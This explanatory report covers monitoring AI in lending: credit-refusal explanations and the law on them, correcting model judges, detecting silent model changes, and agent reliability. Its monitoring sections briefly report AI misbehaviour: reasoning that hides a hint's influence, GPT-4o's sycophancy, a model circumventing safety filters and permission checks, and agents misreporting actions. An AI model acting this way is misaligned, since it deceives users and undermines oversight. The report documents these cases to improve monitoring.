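| More people with short histories are applying | Nothing changes | Share of applicants at each length of history |
| The credit bureau is sending incomplete records | Nothing changes | People who applied twice |

Some software explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, so moving the cut-off can change the reasons it gives. When someone applies twice, their credit history should normally be longer the second time. If many histories have become shorter, the bureau's data is probably at fault.

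Suppose that at the baseline 30 percent of refused applicants had less than two years of history, and half of them received this reason, which gives the original 15 percent. If such applicants now make up 70 percent of refusals and half of them still receive it, the change in mix explains the whole rise to 35 percent. If they still make up 30 percent of refusals, the mix cannot explain the rise. Even if all of them received this reason, the total would be only 30 percent, so the software must now be giving it to applicants with longer histories.

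A change in the mix doesn't show that the model is working well, since the lender has few outcomes for people with short histories. The lender should check whether the people with short histories it approved repay as predicted, and whether the change has lowered group B's approval rate.

### Testing whether the reasons are true

A faithfulness test changes the input that the explanation cites to check whether the score moves. If the lender resets the example applicant's debt to the typical value, the predicted risk falls from 17 to 9 percent. Resetting only history lowers it to 11 percent, and resetting only income lowers it to 16 percent. These drops rank the inputs in the same order as the Shapley values, but their sizes differ because debt and history reinforce each other, and resetting either one removes their joint effect.

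Every quarter, the lender could run this test on 200 randomly chosen refusals. For each refusal, it would reset the cited input and then, separately, an uncited one, and track how often the cited input moved the score more. The test can mislead when two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as the age of the oldest account and the average age of all accounts. Resetting one may have little effect while the other stays the same, so the lender should reset them together. It should also avoid creating impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years of credit history, because the model's training data contained nobody like that.

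In a stricter method, remove and retrain, evaluators delete the inputs that an explanation rates as important, retrain the model and check whether its performance falls. A lender that bought its model usually cannot do this. The method also tests the retrained model, not the one used to refuse the applicant.

**Stability.** A 1 percent change in an applicant's income should rarely change the main reason for a refusal. The lender can make small changes to each sampled application and count how often the reason changes. It should also submit each application twice unchanged, since software that estimates Shapley values from random samples may give different answers. If two inputs have almost equal attributions, the lender should state both. Stability alone is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because software that always printed "high debt" would be perfectly stable.

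**Agreement between methods.** Two reasonable methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on its rule about refusal notices, accepts two ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, a higher number of points is better:

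| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Debt | 25 | 40 | 42 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, the applicant is 15 points short on debt and 10 on history, so debt is the main reason for the rejection. History becomes the main reason when the comparison is with all applicants, because the applicant is then 25 points short on history and 17 on debt. Both calculations are correct, but the comparison with people near the pass mark is more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time.

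Shapley values can disagree with each other for a similar reason. Some software takes its "typical" values from all past applicants, and some only from those who resemble the applicant in other ways. The second method can assign part of the responsibility to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one it does use. For example, the software might attribute part of a refusal to the applicant's neighbourhood although the model scored only income. That may be informative to a researcher, but it would be false to give neighbourhood as a reason for the refusal.

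Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is true either, since two methods can share a weakness. Both may test a model with artificial applications, and a dishonest provider could build a model that detects these and treats them differently from real ones. The lender should use disagreement to choose cases for closer inspection, and rely on the faithfulness test to decide whether a reason is true.

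To measure **coverage**, the lender should count how many refusals come with a specific reason from the part of the process that caused them. If a loan officer refuses somebody who passed the scoring stage, the software might still print the lowest-scoring factor, even though the score didn't cause the refusal. Coverage can also mean how much of the prediction the stated reasons explain. In the three-input example, debt and history account for 10 of the 11 points.

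An applicant may misunderstand a true reason for refusal and so respond in a way that doesn't help. To check for this, the lender could phone 50 refused applicants every quarter and ask why they think they were refused and what they would do about it. An analyst would then make those changes in each application and rescore it to see whether the score improves. If many people plan to close old accounts when this would shorten their credit history, the wording of the reason needs work. This check doesn't test whether explanations help staff catch a model's errors.

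### When a language model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as any other text, and it can look like an explanation while leaving out what led to the answer.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, so they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some types of hint, the models acknowledged the influence only 25 percent of the time.

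The same paper reports results from a companion study of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an extreme case, acknowledged the hint in 93 percent of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers. A deployer that sees only the final answers would therefore miss many of these acknowledgements. *Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

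Keyword counts are a rough measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint played no part in its reasoning. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to an argument that it then actually uses to reach the hinted answer. Its experiments used three small models and hints such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. The objection is reasonable, but a monitor looking for bias still needs to know that the hint influenced the model. If an applicant's name leads a model to look for weaknesses in the application, an accurate account of those weaknesses does not reveal the discrimination.

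*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to find where a hint takes effect in a model's reasoning. The researcher stops the reasoning at some sentence, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts the answers. If the hinted answer becomes much more common after one sentence, that sentence matters. If it becomes gradually more common, the hint is slightly biasing the reasoning throughout.

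A monitor can learn more from what the reasoning mentions than from what it omits. Suppose an improper factor influences 100 of a system's 1,000 answers, and the reasoning mentions the factor only when it had an influence. If the reasoning mentions it in 25 percent of the affected answers, a reviewer finds 25 cases. Of the other 975 answers, 75 are affected, or 7.7 percent compared with 10 percent overall, so the reviewer learns little from the absence of a mention. If the rate were 87.5 percent, only about 1.4 percent of the remaining answers would be affected. But the rate varies so much between models and types of hint that a deployer would have to measure it on its own system, and again after every update.

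Testing the model's behaviour directly is safer than relying on its explanations, which may be false. The deployer can submit pairs of cases that differ only in the suspect factor, such as the applicant's name, and compare the answers over many repetitions.

### What the law requires

In the United States, a lender can break the law by giving a false reason for refusing credit, even if the refusal was justified. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. The CFPB's commentary requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It must disclose the real factor even if applicants cannot see what it has to do with credit, and the CFPB gives the age of a car as an example. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's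 rule that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient.

The lender does not, however, have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The CFPB does not set a number of reasons, but it considers more than four unlikely to help. A notice can therefore comply with the rule and still leave the applicant unsure what to do.

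Recent changes in US policy have not removed these requirements. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one specifically about complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the regulation and its commentary still apply to every scoring system, however complex. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, none of which concerns refusal reasons.

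The European Union's main ruling on explanations came from a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An operator refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good.

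In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in case C-203/22, that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

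The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Such a statement is easy to test. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent, the applicant in the three-input example would have been approved with typical debt (9 percent) but not with a typical credit history (11 percent). Shapley values would list both as reasons without showing this difference. The statement can become outdated if the provider updates the model while the applicant is paying off debts, and the applicant may then still be refused. The lender should keep these statements and rescore them after every model update.

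Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer to explain the part a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it will probably matter most for decisions where a person has the final say. The omnibus did not postpone Article 86 but, as with Articles 72 and 73, the right probably has little practical effect until the rules for classifying stand-alone systems apply in December 2027.

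### Outcomes or reasons

One could argue that organisations should monitor outcomes and stop producing explanations. An analyst can measure approval rates and defaults, whereas a convincing explanation may be false. Checking explanations also takes time that the lender could spend on calibration for group B. And false reasons can harm applicants, for example when someone spends a year paying off debt that had little to do with the refusal.

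The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, takes the opposite view. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why it went against them. The Court of Justice described the purpose of the right to an explanation under the GDPR in much the same way.

BEUC's argument is stronger when the error concerns one person. Suppose 1 percent of the lender's refusals, about 41 a month, result from mistakes in credit records. Correcting them all would raise the approval rate by 0.4 percentage points, less than the rate typically varies by chance from month to month. Monitoring outcomes would almost certainly miss these errors, but an applicant who has never missed a payment can spot the mistake immediately if the reason given for refusal is "missed payments".

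Outcomes are better evidence than explanations for judging whether the model works, but people who are refused a loan still need reasons. If the lender cannot get reasons from its model that pass a faithfulness test, it should consider a simpler model, even if that model predicts defaults slightly less well.

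## Monitoring chatbots and agents

Suppose the lender also runs a chatbot, built on a large language model that it rents from a provider. Customers ask it about interest rates, missed payments and early repayment. A good answer can take many forms, so software can't check it against an answer key the way it compares predicted defaults with actual ones. The same question may get different answers on the same day, and the provider can change the model without telling anyone.

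The answers vary for two reasons. First, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Second, the probabilities themselves fluctuate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a provider processes each request in a batch with others and often sends successive requests to different machines, which can slightly alter the calculation. When they sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages. A deployer can turn off the random choice on many models, but its chatbot's answers may still vary.

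### Grading a sample of real conversations

Each month the lender draws 10,000 of the chatbot's answers at random. Complaints are worth reading too, but including them in this sample would make the error rate look far too high. Several answers from one conversation provide less information about the error rate than the same number from different customers, since a chatbot that misunderstands the first question will often get the next ones wrong. Graders also need to see the earlier part of each conversation, because an answer can be correct on its own but contradict an earlier one.

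Before anyone grades the text, software replaces names, addresses and account numbers with neutral labels. It will miss some identifying details, such as a customer mentioning that they own the only bakery in a village, so someone should check a few hundred cleaned conversations by hand. Cleaning also removes the names an analyst would need to check whether the chatbot treats some customers worse, so the lender has to test that separately, with pairs of questions that differ only in the name.

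A model judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, then checks all 10,000 answers. It needs narrow questions, such as "Does the interest rate in this answer match the price list?", and the documents to answer them. A broad question like "Is this a good answer?" leaves the standard up to the judge. The judge flags any answer that fails at least one question. People grade a random 300 of these answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

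### Correcting the judge

Suppose the judge flags 6 percent of the 10,000 answers. Among the 300 that people also graded, it flags 5 percent and they flag 9 percent. The judge therefore flags four percentage points too few, and the corrected rate is

9% + (6% − 5%) = 10%

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a more general version, which multiplies the bracket by a number λ that the analyst chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ at 1, the result is 10 percent. With λ at 0, the judge's verdicts have no effect and the estimate stays at the 9 percent that people found, which would be sensible if those verdicts were close to random.

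The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. In this example, the 300 answers divide as follows.

| | People flagged | People passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Judge passed | 15 | 270 | 285 |
| Total | 27 | 273 | 300 |

The 95 percent interval for the corrected rate is about 7 to 13 percent. The 300 human grades alone would give an interval of about 6 to 12 percent, so thousands of extra verdicts from this judge make the estimate only slightly more precise. If people graded 1,200 answers instead of 300, the interval would be about half as wide. Human graders are still needed alongside automatic grading, and Rao and colleagues list the balance between the two as an open question.

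Another correction uses the judge's error rates. The judge caught 12 of the 27 bad answers, a sensitivity of 44 percent, and passed 270 of the 273 good ones, a specificity of 99 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978, originally for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

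This gives 0.049 / 0.433, or 11.3 percent. The difference from 10 percent is well within the uncertainty, but the two methods diverge if the lender reuses old human grades to save money. Suppose that next month 18 percent of answers are bad and the judge's error rates are unchanged. The judge will then flag 8.9 percent of them all. With last month's human grades, the first method estimates that 12.9 percent are bad, while the second correctly estimates 18 percent.

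The denominator of the formula is known as Youden's J. Because it is 0.43 here, a ten-point rise in bad answers raises the judge's flags by only 4.3 points, so a chart of uncorrected flags shows less than half of any deterioration. The sensitivity is also very uncertain because it is estimated from only 27 bad answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then collecting more human grades for whichever type of answer, good or bad, contributes most to the uncertainty.

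The second method fails if the judge's error rates change, and they can change when the provider replaces the model. Fiedler had two judges grade answers to exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In mathematics, the better judge had a J of 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's. In biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler applied one model's correction to both, one comparison gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. People should therefore grade a new sample after every change of model, before the lender compares the old chatbot with the new one.

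### How judges go wrong

A model that judges two answers may systematically prefer the first one, the longer one, or one it wrote itself. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, CoBBLEr, found signs of bias in about 40 percent of comparisons. The paper also notes that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as models.

The direction of the bias differs between models. Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the judges compared answers by Gemini and Claude, they did not consistently favor their own model family. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that also read images and found that length swayed them even more than order did. These judges also tended to give their own answers higher scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias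 in LLM Judges* (2026) considers this self-preference particularly worrying because it can directly invalidate an evaluation. In Fiedler's biology test, however, a judge from the Gemma family and one from another company were both much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so a judge's difficulty grading a model's answers does not always depend on whether the two share a family.

A constant bias in the judge has little effect on a trend, but the trend can mislead when the chatbot changes in a way that makes the judge more lenient. If an update makes answers a third longer, a judge biased towards long answers will flag fewer of them, and the lender will see an improvement that its customers don't. The lender can test for this bias by adding a sentence of empty filler to 100 answers and counting how many verdicts change. When it compares two versions of the chatbot, it should show the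 judge each pair of answers in both orders.

The judge is also a rented model that its provider can change. The lender should therefore keep the 300 human-graded answers and have each new version of the judge grade them again. Otherwise, if a new version grades more strictly, the lender could mistake the lower scores for a decline in the chatbot's answers.

### Catching silent changes

The lender resubmits old applications every week, and it can test the chatbot in a similar way, but it has to compare the rate of correct answers instead of individual answers. Suppose it writes 200 test questions, and at the baseline the chatbot answers 180 of them correctly every time and the other 20 correctly half the time. The chatbot will average 190 correct answers per run, and the total will typically vary by about two by chance. A run with only 182 correct would be strong evidence of a change.

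The lender should send the questions both to the finished chatbot, with its built-in instructions and the documents it looks up, and directly to the provider's model. If only the finished chatbot gets worse, the cause is probably in the lender's own software. Some tests should be long conversations, or ones that resume after a break, because a fault may never appear in a single question and answer.

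Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper check for changes in the model itself. It uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers return along with the answer. The auditor repeatedly sends a single letter and asks for one token back, then averages each token's log probability and compares the averages with those from an earlier period. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor shuffles the requests between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

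In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, this method distinguished altered from original models with an AUC of 0.915. A test of 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and a method that compares longer responses reached 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with the first method would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer responses.

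The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach a particular model, at ten providers for more than four months. They found nine likely changes at Fireworks' 14 endpoints, a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 at Chutes' 71 endpoints, a rate of 0.8. Some of these changes may be harmless, such as new hardware, because the method detects any systematic difference and does not measure whether answers got worse. The lender could use the method as a cheap way to decide when to run its 200 questions.

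Only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts on the border between different outputs, where even a tiny change to the model noticeably alters how often each appears. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of this kind.

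A provider might also send only some requests to a different model, perhaps a cheaper one at busy times. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that detected this when 10 percent of requests were substituted, using a few hundred queries that cost cents. The audit also stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 tested endpoints that made no substitutions.

### Agents that must succeed every time

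An agent takes actions, such as changing a customer's payment date or issuing a refund. Its average success rate doesn't measure how consistently it does the same task, which matters when that task recurs. For example, two agents can both succeed in 90 percent of attempts even if one has a 90 percent chance at every task while the other always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth.

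| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds at least once in 8 attempts | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Succeeds in all 8 attempts | 43% | 90% |

The last row is a measure called pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. If an agent's chance of success at a task is p and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding in all k attempts is p^k, here 0.9^8 = 0.43. The analyst calculates this for each task and then averages the results.

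In practice nobody knows p, so the lender runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. It then calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs and k = 3, four of the ten possible groups qualify, so the estimate is 40 percent. Cubing the observed 80 percent success rate would give 51 percent, but that method's estimates are too high on average.

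The two agents fail equally often for customers who each ask once. Agent Y is still easier to manage, because the lender can identify the tasks it fails at and give them to staff. Agent X would probably fail at least once within the year on a task it repeats every month, such as a report to the bank's supervisor.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and simulated customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. They scored the consistency of its outcomes as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds at each task half the time. Agent X would score 0.64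 and agent Y 1. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside the overall success rate.

Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, although the models became much more accurate. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each attempt but in a different order. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, and the researchers used only one software setup for each set of tasks. Deployers should therefore calculate the study's measures for their own agents.

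To measure recovery from faults, the researchers made tools fail or return errors 20 percent of the time, then divided the agent's success rate with these faults by its normal success rate. If the lender's agent succeeds at 90 percent of tasks normally and 81 percent with faults, it scores 0.90. Most models did well on this test but had more trouble when the researchers just reworded the instructions. A deployer might not think to test rewording, even though customers will ask for the same thing in hundreds of ways.

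The lender should report every severe violation individually, because an overall safety score can hide one. Rabanser and colleagues weight a minor violation of the agent's rules at 0.25, a moderate one at 0.5 and a severe one at 1. They multiply the average weight by the share of tasks with a violation and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the lender's agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 tasks, 16 times in a minor way, three times moderately and once severely, by sending one customer's financial history to another. The average weight is 0.325, and the safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.325, or 0.994, which looks excellent despite the leak. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score for this reason. In the customer service test, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

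An earlier review had found mistakes in 24 of the customer service test's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the full set, agents that had solved a task correctly and confidently sometimes looked overconfident because the answer key was wrong. The lender should check its own test questions for similar mistakes before it blames the agent. It should also check its database to see what the agent did, since an agent may report a refund it never issued or leave actions out of its stated reasoning.

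### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describe different methods for measuring political bias, which has no agreed ground truth.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, with five on each of 100 topics, from charged liberal to charged conservative | 1,350 pairs from opposing sides, on 150 topics |
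| What the judge looks for | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Equal quality of help for both sides, mention of opposing views, refusals |
| Judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Results | On a scale where 0 is unbiased, 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o; about 30% lower for GPT-5 models | Even-handed in 97% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5, 66% for Llama 4 |

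OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses showed signs of political bias. But most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one response in 200 were political, almost 2 percent of the political ones could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01 percent. The estimate would also be low if the judge missed most biased answers, and OpenAI published no correction for the judge's errors.

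Anthropic used its own model to judge its own models, which could bias the grades in their favor, so it had other models grade a subsample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of individual verdicts and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. Agreement between models shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but they could still make the same mistakes. The largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

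Anthropic repeats this test for new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports an even-handedness score of 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 without built-in instructions, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. In Anthropic's chat product, which has instructions to be even-handed, Fable 5.1 scored about the same as other recent models. A deployer that writes its own instructions can't assume either result applies to its chatbot.

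These prepared prompts provide a baseline, but they don't show what people use a chatbot for. To find out, a company can have a model summarise each conversation, leaving out personal details, then group similar summaries and show analysts only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic described a tool of this kind, Clio, in 2024. Such tools suit broad questions, such as whether customers have started asking a lender's chatbot for tax advice. They are less useful for finding a rare fault, because an engineer usually needs the individual conversation.

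Anthropic also monitors its models when its own staff use them. According to the system card, this monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up less than 0.01 percent of the outputs monitored, so a random sample of 10,000 would typically contain one at most. To find events this rare, a deployer has to check every action automatically and have people read the suspicious ones.

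### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

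OpenAI's prepared tests generally gave good results before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead on the strength of the positive results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

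Early use and user feedback exposed the problem within two days. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's built-in instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because people tend to like being agreed with. Training had also made the model better at earning approval, so approval was no longer an independent check on it. A lender could measure sycophancy directly by having test customers make false claims, such as that they can skip two payments without a fee, and counting how often the chatbot agrees. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

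### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three technical faults made Claude's answers worse for some users, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the faults overlapped.

| Fault | Began | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix began on 4 September |
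| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler | Late August | The software that picks the next token sometimes dropped the most probable one | Rollbacks on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's next messages tended to go to the same server, so a few people were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

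Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks all missed the faults, and releasing changes to a small group first did not reveal them either. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still pass a test despite making them. The evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The compiler fault was also erratic, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

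Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints until late that month, when it opened an investigation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect the increase to that day's change. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in a public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

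The lender's figures illustrate why a sample would have missed the early stage. Suppose 10 percent of answers are normally bad, and a request that goes to the wrong server gets a bad answer half the time. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the overall rate of bad answers rises by only 0.3 percentage points. The lender's judge would flag 0.14 points more answers, but chance alone typically moves the flagged rate in a sample of 10,000 by about 0.2 points. With 16 percent affected, the flagged rate would rise by 2.8 points, which the sample would clearly show.

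A provider that recorded which server produced each answer could have found the fault earlier. The same sample would contain about 80 answers from the wrong servers, and the judge would flag about 18 of them instead of the usual four. Customers can't see which server they reach, so only the provider can make this comparison. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers.

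### Claude Code in 2026

Users again noticed first when three changes made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. One was the reduction in default reasoning effort. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how the other two got past the company's checks.

On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do this again at every later step of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews by people and machines, several kinds of automated test, and internal use all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. A test set of short, fresh conversations would never have triggered the bug.

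The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions one line at a time, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. None of the three changes affected customers who used the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface, so a fixed set of prompts sent that way would not have revealed a problem.

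By then, Fortune reported, several customers had cancelled their subscriptions and users complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. Anthropic says people who sent specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults. It now plans to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

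The lender has far fewer users than Anthropic, so it may receive only a few complaints about a serious fault. It can make each one more useful by adding a report button that saves the conversation (with the customer's consent), the model's version and the chatbot's current instructions.

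## Setting thresholds and alarms

An organisation turns a measure into an alarm by deciding at what value someone must look into it or act. The hypothetical lender provisionally set its alarms at a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 and a default rate above 6 percent. It can now compare both limits with how much its figures vary in an ordinary month.

### Harm and chance

A harm threshold is the largest acceptable decline in performance. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues would set it at a clinically meaningful drop, and a lender might set it at the point where losses on bad loans exceed its interest income. A statistical threshold marks a change too large to attribute to chance, usually two or three standard errors from the baseline.

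A harm threshold alone fails when there is little data. The lender's 6 percent limit works for all its loans together, where it equals 353 defaults. That is above the expected 294 by about 3.5 times the usual chance variation. But a branch that makes 100 loans a month would exceed the limit by chance in nearly one month out of four, or about three false alarms a year.

When there is a lot of data, a statistical threshold alone flags differences too small to matter. A bank that made 588,000 loans a month could reliably distinguish a default rate of 5.1 percent from one of 5.0 percent, but it would be unlikely to rebuild its model over the difference.

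The lender needs both kinds of limit for its selection-rate ratio. Chance typically moves the monthly ratio by about 0.02, so a fall from 0.90 to below 0.84 is almost certainly a real change. Someone should investigate once the ratio reaches 0.84, when group B is getting 72 fewer approvals a month than it did at 0.90. At 0.80 it is getting 120 fewer, and the lender needs to decide how to respond.

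### Forty measures, two false alarms a week

Suppose the lender tracks 40 independent measures and tests each one every week at the 5 percent level, so that an unchanged measure raises an alarm one week in 20. It will get an average of two false alarms a week (40 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one in any given week is 87 percent (1 − 0.95^40). Real measures are correlated, because one bad month for defaults affects several of them. The average is still two a week, but the false alarms tend to come in clusters, which makes them look more convincing.

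The cheapest remedy is to drop every measure that nobody would act on. The lender can then sort the rest by urgency.

| Urgency | Alarm | Who looks |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | A score changes on the 500 old applications, or a data field arrives empty | Owner or deputy |
| Within a week | Ratio below 0.84, or defaults above their limit | Analyst |
| Next monthly meeting | Drift in one input, or a change in the mix of refusal reasons | Everyone who works on the model |

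The first row contains alarms that chance cannot explain.

An analyst can also make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent among the 40 tests, which leaves 0.125 percent for each and reduces the chance of any false alarm in a week to about 5 percent. But a measure then has to move by 3.2 standard errors instead of 2.0 to raise an alarm, so the lender will miss more real changes.

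Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised. The usual procedure starts from each measure's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. To limit that expected share to 10 percent, the analyst sorts the 40 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.10 × 1/40, the second smallest with 0.10 × 2/40, and so on. The analyst then raises an alarm for the largest p-value below its limit and for every smaller one.

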